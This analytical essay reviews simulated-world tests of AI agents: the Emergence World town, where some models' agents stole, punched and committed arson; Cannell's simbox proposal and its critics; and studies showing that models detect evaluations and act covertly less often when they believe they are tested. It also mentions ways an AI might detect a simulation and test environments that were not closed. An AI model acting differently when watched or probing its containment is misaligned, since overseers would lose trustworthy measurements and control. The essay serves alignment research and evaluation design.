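Agents committed every crime in Emergence World with a tool that the designers had supplied for it. Akkil and colleagues say that these tools exist to create moral dilemmas. The prompt listed punching as one way to meet an agent's need for influence, though it added that violence was criminal. One agent's role description included the instruction "take what you can". The arson tool came with a warning to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

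All five towns had the same tools and instructions, so these can't explain why Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude agents none. But the tools and instructions strongly affect the number of crimes in any one town. There would have been no arson without an arson tool, and there might have been fewer punches if the prompt hadn't connected punching with influence. The counts measure how each model responded to this particular setup.

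Voting rules can distort a result in the same way. In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour, which both the paper and the blog post call a "rubber-stamp" pattern. But a proposal passed automatically once it had the proposer's vote and six more. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, so voting on most proposals probably ended before the last three agents had voted, and some of them might have objected.

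The agents may also have treated the town as fiction. Two of the tool descriptions call the other agents "characters", and a model trained on novels and games may take this as a cue to play a villain. Emergence AI reports that one agent, Mira, tried to find out whether its billboard posts could influence the human operators, so it evidently wrote as if there were people outside the town. The results are still relevant if the agents were role-playing, because companies also give their agents roles, and stealing in character is still stealing. But a company's instructions would rarely mention revenge or chaos. Running the same town with plainly worded tools would show how much the wording affects the agents' behaviour.

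### The case for long runs

Emergence AI compares most tests of agents to exams, with a separate task, a clean environment and a score within hours. It argues that such tests can't reveal alliances, changing rules or one agent's gradual influence on another. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar argument that long studies in rich environments are needed to understand how groups of agents will work in real workplaces.

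Some events in the mixed town support this. Flora set fire to three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12, and Kade didn't retaliate until day 10. An hour-long test would have missed all of this. The two Claude agents wrote papers that cited each other's work, which no one would have thought to test for, and one of them built a monument to agents that had died. Long, open runs are a good way to discover such behaviour.

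Long runs are less clearly necessary for finding the most violent model. In the Grok town, agents were punching, threatening and robbing one another within the first 90 minutes of the published log. Akkil and colleagues say that the towns had clearly diverged within a week, and suggest that early signs could predict later outcomes. If so, short runs might often be enough. But testing such predictions would take many long runs, since a pattern found in five towns could easily fail to hold in another.

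Live news and weather make the town more like a real workplace, but they also make a run harder to repeat and the causes of what happens in it harder to trace. The researchers can switch off the live news and weather when they need identical conditions.

### Changing one rule

*The Energy Society* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment with five agents that must also earn energy to survive. The agents normally discuss their plans before choosing jobs. The researchers removed this discussion in both a competitive and a cooperative version of the world, repeated the runs, and reported averages with their spread.

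The agents survived better without discussion because talking had used up energy. But they collided more often over jobs, an average of 21.0 times in the competitive version (spread 4.4) and 21.4 times in the cooperative one (spread 2.5). They also took fewer risks, even though they had more energy to spare. Hard jobs fell from 38.1% to 20% of attempts in the competitive version and from 36.1% to 22.5% in the cooperative one.

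This is much better evidence about communication than anything in Emergence World, because the agents, jobs and other rules stayed the same. But removing the discussion also saved the agents energy, as well as depriving them of information. A version in which talking uses no energy would help separate these effects.

A ranking of models from one simulated town may reflect the town's resources as much as the models. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) varied the model and the share of agents that started out altruistic in both a harsh and a rich environment, with ten independent runs per condition. In the harsh environment, the effect of altruism depended on whether the model was large or small. In the rich one, societies of smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, and altruists sometimes took too little and starved.

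*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of language models in GovSim failed to preserve their shared resource, but it favours tests that specify the environment over treating cooperation as a fixed trait of a model.

Researchers with limited resources often have to choose between testing more settings and running each one more times. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tests 96 combinations of rules for a society of 20 agents, with one run per combination, and describes this as exploratory. Such a design can still indicate a rule's average effect, because each rule is on in many runs and off in many others, but it can't show how reliable the result for any one combination is.

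### When the rates would mean something

Researchers would need enough runs to estimate the crime rate in a simulated town before they could use it to draw conclusions about agents at work. They can get an idea of how many from the competitive version of *The Energy Society*, where the number of collisions had a spread of 4.4. If that is a standard deviation, estimating the average to within one collision with 95% confidence would take about 73 runs, and estimating it to within two would take about 18. Results from a 15-day town with thousands of actions per agent might well vary more.

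Researchers would also need to count opportunities, because one theft after a single chance to steal is very different from one theft after a thousand chances. As with the mislabelled kettles, they could then multiply the rate of theft per opportunity by how often such opportunities arise in real work, a frequency that has to come from records of real systems. The rate per opportunity should also stay roughly the same when researchers reword the prompt, change which model has which role, or offer other ways to earn energy. If it doesn't, the target must match the town in those respects too.

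Finally, researchers have to compare the simulation with its target. If the target is human society, people can take part in the same world. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares human players with agents based on GPT-4, both with and without communication. The rules and available actions are the same, but the comparison isn't exact because the people talk aloud while the agents exchange text in turns. If the target is a company's team of agents, researchers could simulate several ways of organising the team, predict which would lead to the most violations, and then check the prediction against the logs of the real teams.

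## Closed simulated worlds for testing alignment

The agents in Emergence World had already learned about towns, thieves and AI experiments from human text, so it was hard to tell whether an agent that stole was just playing the part of a thief. Jacob Cannell proposed a way around this problem in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). He wanted to raise agents from scratch in a simulated world that contains no information about ours, watch how they treat one another, and bring only the designs that do well into our world. His post presents a plan without experimental results, so for now people can judge most of it only by argument.

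### How a simbox would work

Cannell uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which one agent steers the world in the direction that others would steer it if they could. "LOVE" stands for learning other's values or empowerment, where empowerment roughly means having many future options. His agents would first seek empowerment for themselves, which he thinks drives learning, and as they matured, they would come to seek it for others.

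The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would look like Minecraft, and eventually like a lifelike fantasy world. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The designers choose a type of mind and a world, usually one with magic and little technology.
2. The agents grow up in the world and learn by cooperating and competing.
3. Events lead some of them into situations where their choices greatly affect the others.
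4. People outside the world score those choices.
5. Designs that score well go on to harder worlds, and the best is finally trained in ours.

Panels of randomly picked human judges would score the agents, and programs would later learn to predict their ratings. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. Since no scores enter the world, an agent can't learn to please the judges. But the designers do see the scores, and if they try hundreds of designs and keep the highest-scoring one, they may end up with one whose agents merely look good to judges. Selecting designs this way puts less pressure on agents to look good than rewarding each agent directly would.

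In the last and hardest test, one agent gains great magical powers and faces a choice. It can bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, at the cost of its own life, or it can rule forever at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of several such worlds and asking which world they would like to live in again. He compares this to a mechanism from economics that measures a decision by its effect on everyone else. For agent i, the score would be

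Σ [uⱼ(with i's decision) − uⱼ(without it)],

where the sum runs over all the other agents j, and uⱼ is how good the outcome is for j. Suppose there are nine others. A spell that is worth 3 to each of them scores 27, even if it costs the caster 20, and a seizure of power that costs each of them 4 scores −36.

The plan depends on three premises:

- The agents do not know that anyone is testing them.
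- Their world is rich enough to bring out their values.
- What the test finds still holds outside.

### Hiding the test

Cannell's agents would have no words for computation or simulation. Their senses would fit their own world, so an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to find it strange than we have to question three dimensions. He argues that intelligence alone wouldn't let them discover the simulation, because what a mind can work out depends on what it has had a chance to learn. A genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, but would more likely have become a farmer.

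Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that anyone could fool a very capable AI about whether it is in a simulation. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the website for his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives several clues the AI could use. Reality is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it has far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its physics could also plausibly produce the people who built the AI, which the rules of Minecraft could not. Soares has suggested that an AI could check for spare computing power by trying to factor a very large number.

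These clues would mostly help an AI recognise reality once it got there. They count heavily against a different plan, in which a superintelligence at large in our world behaves well because it thinks it may still be in training. Cannell's plan only needs an agent not to suspect a simulation while it is inside one, and an agent that has never seen a larger world has nothing to compare its own with. What an agent can detect depends on what it can observe, as "AI in a vat" showed for a deck of cards.

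Some of the clues are visible from inside, however, such as the lack of any explanation for the world's inhabitants. *Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic but doubtful assessment of the proposal, argues that people don't fully understand their origins either, and that this isn't why they wonder about simulations. Magic could also supply a coherent origin story. The reviewer adds that a simbox wouldn't have enough computing power for a godlike mind. Cannell concedes that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outside world from very little, but he expects it to need about as much computing power as a whole civilisation, which the operators would notice. The first premise is therefore fairly plausible for agents of roughly human ability, but much less so for the more powerful ones that people worry about most.

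Agents could also behave well because they believe in the wrong judge. If they come to think that gods reward kindness after death, they have a selfish reason to be kind, and the test reveals little about their values. Cannell considers this a bigger challenge than escape, because human societies have developed such beliefs again and again. He takes some hope from Confucianism, which was not much concerned with an afterlife, and from the variety of Greek philosophy. The designers could write belief systems without divine judgement, or with gods who judge people by rules that have nothing to do with kindness. (He mentions an Aztec paradise for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases.)

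The reviewer thinks Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble humans here. One could test this by raising agents of the same design in two worlds, one with watchful gods and one without, and comparing their behavior. The test would resemble the gridworld in which a supervisor is present in only half the runs.

### How rich the world has to be

A world that resembles ours gives better evidence of how an agent would behave here, but it also gives the agent more hints that machines can simulate worlds. The *Blog post review* treats this trade-off as a main concern. Cannell suggests using magic in place of advanced technology. A spell can stand in for a nuclear weapon, and a resurrection charm for uploading a mind to a computer, so testers can see how an agent handles dangerous powers without showing it a computer.

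Size is another problem. The reviewer thinks that a small village would expose many kinds of psychopath, but that testing how an agent treats outsiders requires a larger society. Cannell plans to save computing power as video games do, by simulating in detail only what the agents are looking at, and he points out that games already fill huge landscapes with background characters. These techniques make a world look big, but a commenter on the review objected that the test is useless unless the other inhabitants are intelligent and humanlike, and that creating such minds is far harder than running them. Language models could now play the villagers quite convincingly, but they know a great deal about our world and could spoil the experiment by mentioning something like a computer.

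Agents in a poor world may also have modest ambitions. A villager who could never own more than one field may seem content with it, but that is little evidence of what the same kind of mind would do if it could control a continent. The reviewer would therefore prefer most simboxes to appear able to support astronomical amounts of computing. But then an agent may try to build a planet-sized computer. Its failure might reveal the simulation, or the operators might have to shut the world down.

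Cannell replied that minds in a simbox would not be made of matter, so its physics would not allow anyone to build a computer. This avoids the failed machine, but it also removes the temptations to acquire more hardware and to copy itself, two of the main ones an AI would face in our world. Magic would have to replace these too, perhaps with a potion that makes the drinker cleverer and a spell that duplicates the caster. The designers would need to think of each temptation in advance, and they would learn nothing about the ones they missed.

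Even a rich world provides few of the choices that matter most. If each run ends with one victor's decision, testers need about 300 runs with no bad decisions to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of victors would choose badly. Testers could instead save a victor just before the decision and repeat the decision many times with the details changed. That would take much less computation, but all the copies would have lived the same life, so the results would apply only to that agent and not to the design in general.

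### Growing up without human text

Cannell argues that simboxes need not cost much. Developers have to train many experimental agents anyway, and if they train them all in closed worlds, the only extra expense is one final training run in our world. He estimates that a mind the size of a human brain needs about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Raising one for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, therefore takes around 10²⁵ operations, which he priced in 2022 at less than $10 million.

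One critic answered that current models train quickly because people have already written the text they learn from. A closed world can't use that text, so its inhabitants would have to produce their own. Cannell roughly estimates that the language model GPT-3 learned from the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience. A hundred agents living at normal speed would need fifty years to accumulate that much experience.

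Cannell expected agents to learn more like people do, from about twenty years of experience. A hundred copies of one mind, running in parallel, could gather that much in about ten weeks. He would put each copy in its own world so that the copies never meet.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone can build a mind that needs so little experience. Cannell thought it unlikely that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would lead to general intelligence in their existing form. Since then, the most capable systems have come from training on enormous amounts of human text, and no one has built a comparable system without it. A developer who used a simbox today would have to pay for an additional run and also give up the training method that works best.

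Memory is another limit. Cannell estimates that a thousand graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents share most of their skills, concepts and memories. Such agents are not independent observations. They may also get on well simply because they are so alike, which would make their society a poor place to study how an agent treats strangers.

### Leaving the box

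Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, strongly favours simbox testing but doubts that good results would carry over, since the same training procedure might produce aligned agents in the simbox and misaligned ones outside. He writes that keeping agents ignorant of computation is a great idea for containing them but a terrible one for making the test resemble reality. He is especially worried about what happens when an agent first learns about computation. For example, an agent that cares about people and has always thought of minds as separate from matter might not know whether a program that imitates a dead friend counts as a person.

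Cannell replied that people born in the year 0 and in the year 2000 are about equally well aligned with one another, and that a good design should be at least as robust. He added that the designers could include analogues of technology where necessary.

He compares people with the same kind of brain who grew up in different worlds. This fits his plan, which carries over the design of a mind, not the grown agent, so no agent would have to leave its village and discover that its life had been a test. But the agent that finally enters our world would be a new, untested individual with an upbringing that no earlier agent had. A design could produce kind agents only because kindness happened to benefit them in every village, just as CoinRun agents learned to run right because the coin was always at the right end of the level. And since no human of either period has had unchecked power over everyone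 else, history is not much of a guide to the case that simboxes are meant to test.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to use a simbox. Researchers can test a theory of why a design should produce aligned agents, or they can work without a theory and adjust the design until the results look good. He prefers the first, because researchers can use the theory to identify how the design might fail and build worlds that would bring out those failures. Cannell thinks researchers mostly have to settle for the second, since most progress in deep learning came from tinkering. Byrnes thinks Cannell's plan contains more theory than Cannell claims. He also thinks people should already be working on secure simulation software, as long as they treat simboxes as an extra layer of protection and not as the main reason to expect safety.

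If a design regularly produces tyrants in a simulated village, that seems a good reason to abandon it, however much the village differs from our world. Good behavior in the village is much weaker evidence that the design is safe, because the agents may behave differently in our world.

### Models that have read about tests

Present language models don't fit Cannell's design. Their training text describes computers, AI companies and safety tests, and probably includes his post. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he warned against even trying to test a mind that has absorbed much of the internet, because it might manipulate its keepers, and knowing it was in a simulation could spoil the results. Filtering the training text would help only a little. A model that has never read about safety tests can still detect signs of a simulation, such as a company email server with only twelve messages,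 and a filter strict enough to remove everything modern would leave very little text. Containing the model is also a practical problem, since some test environments turned out not to be closed in 2026.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* states that today's AIs can already tell in many circumstances. Researchers measure this awareness by asking a model whether a given conversation comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for signs of such recognition in its internal activity.

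Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) used the first method in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had models estimate how likely each was to come from a test. A model's score was the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen item from a test than to one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats. Asking directly shows whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

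The other common method counts how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run, though a single run can't show how typical such a rise is. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report that Anthropic released with the model in September 2025, gave a rate of about 13% of conversations in its automated tests. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also probably understate awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

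Awareness matters only if behaviour changes with it. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of the tests it takes for real and never in those it recognises. If it recognises a share a of them, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − a) × m.

If m is 10%, a model that recognises a fifth of its tests misbehaves in 8% of them, which is close to its real rate. A model that recognises nine-tenths misbehaves in 1%, so the testers would think it ten times safer than it is. The error is smaller if the model also mistakes some real work for a test and behaves well there.

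Some experiments indicate that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding mistakes or withholding information. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested, so the researchers altered this part of the reasoning to measure its effect. Covert actions became less common when models believed they were being tested and more common when they believed they were not. Awareness of being tested therefore explains some of the improvement, though not necessarily most of it.

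Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity linked to recognising tests, and in some cases misbehaviour became more common. Such interventions provide the best evidence available because they change the model's belief about being tested without changing the test, but suppressing one pattern of activity may affect other things too. By early 2026, the problem was serious enough that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect its usual tests to provide much evidence either way.

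Developers can respond by making their tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real work. Cannell's approach was the opposite, since he wanted the agent to know nothing about our world.

### What the makers owe the inhabitants

Running a simbox means deceiving its inhabitants about everything outside their world and exposing them to danger, loss and death. This harms nobody if they have no experiences, but the better the test, the harder it is to be confident that they have none. The second premise requires inhabitants intelligent and humanlike enough for their treatment of one another to be informative, and those same qualities would make their suffering matter morally.

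Philosophers had raised the general problem before Cannell's post. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI could resemble us in every way that matters morally, and would then deserve similar consideration. Creating it would not reduce our duties to it and would probably add to them, giving us obligations like those of a parent to a child or a god to its creatures. On this view, the operators of a simbox can't excuse themselves by pointing out that its inhabitants would not otherwise exist.

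Cannell accepts that the makers have such obligations, but thinks they must weigh them against the danger of losing the future to a selfish AI. He suggests some easy concessions, such as avoiding pain or faking some of it. Faking it could work quite well for background characters, because a test of kindness requires only that the agent being tested believe someone is suffering. It would work less well for the tested agents themselves if hardship helps shape their values.

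He would also archive every agent of moral worth so that it could live again later. Storing 10 terabytes, his rough figure for one mind, cost about $100 a year, and he expects that running a mind will eventually take 10 watts, or about $10 worth of electricity a year. Keeping this promise would therefore be affordable if technology develops as he hopes, but the people responsible may not keep it, and a second life doesn't undo what happened in the first. The agents also can't consent to the test, because its purpose requires that they not know about it.

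Some versions of the idea involve mistreating agents as well as deceiving them. In 2023, a reader warned the supporter of a similar plan that an agent released into our world might turn on its makers because they had deceived it and destroyed others of its kind. In response, the supporter proposed that human-controlled characters should lie to agents, insult them and treat them horribly, to check that the agents stayed loyal even after becoming more powerful than their tormentors. The supporter admitted that this might be very cruel.

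Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe the conflict in general terms. Acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Measures against one danger can increase the other. Simboxes are a clear example because their usefulness depends on deception and confinement. Schwitzgebel (2023) drew a stricter conclusion, arguing that if we are too afraid of a superintelligent AI to treat it as we ought to, we should not create it.

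Defenders of simboxes can argue that other people will build such systems anyway, and that a world with untested ones may be worse for humans and AIs alike. This argument has some force, but it justifies only tests that would reduce the danger. So if good behaviour in a closed world is weak evidence about behaviour in ours, it is harder to justify deceiving and endangering the inhabitants to get that evidence. Researchers could start with simple agents in a text adventure, where the moral harm is probably negligible. The harm would be greatest in the last test, because a whole society of humanlike minds would have to live and die for researchers to observe one decision.
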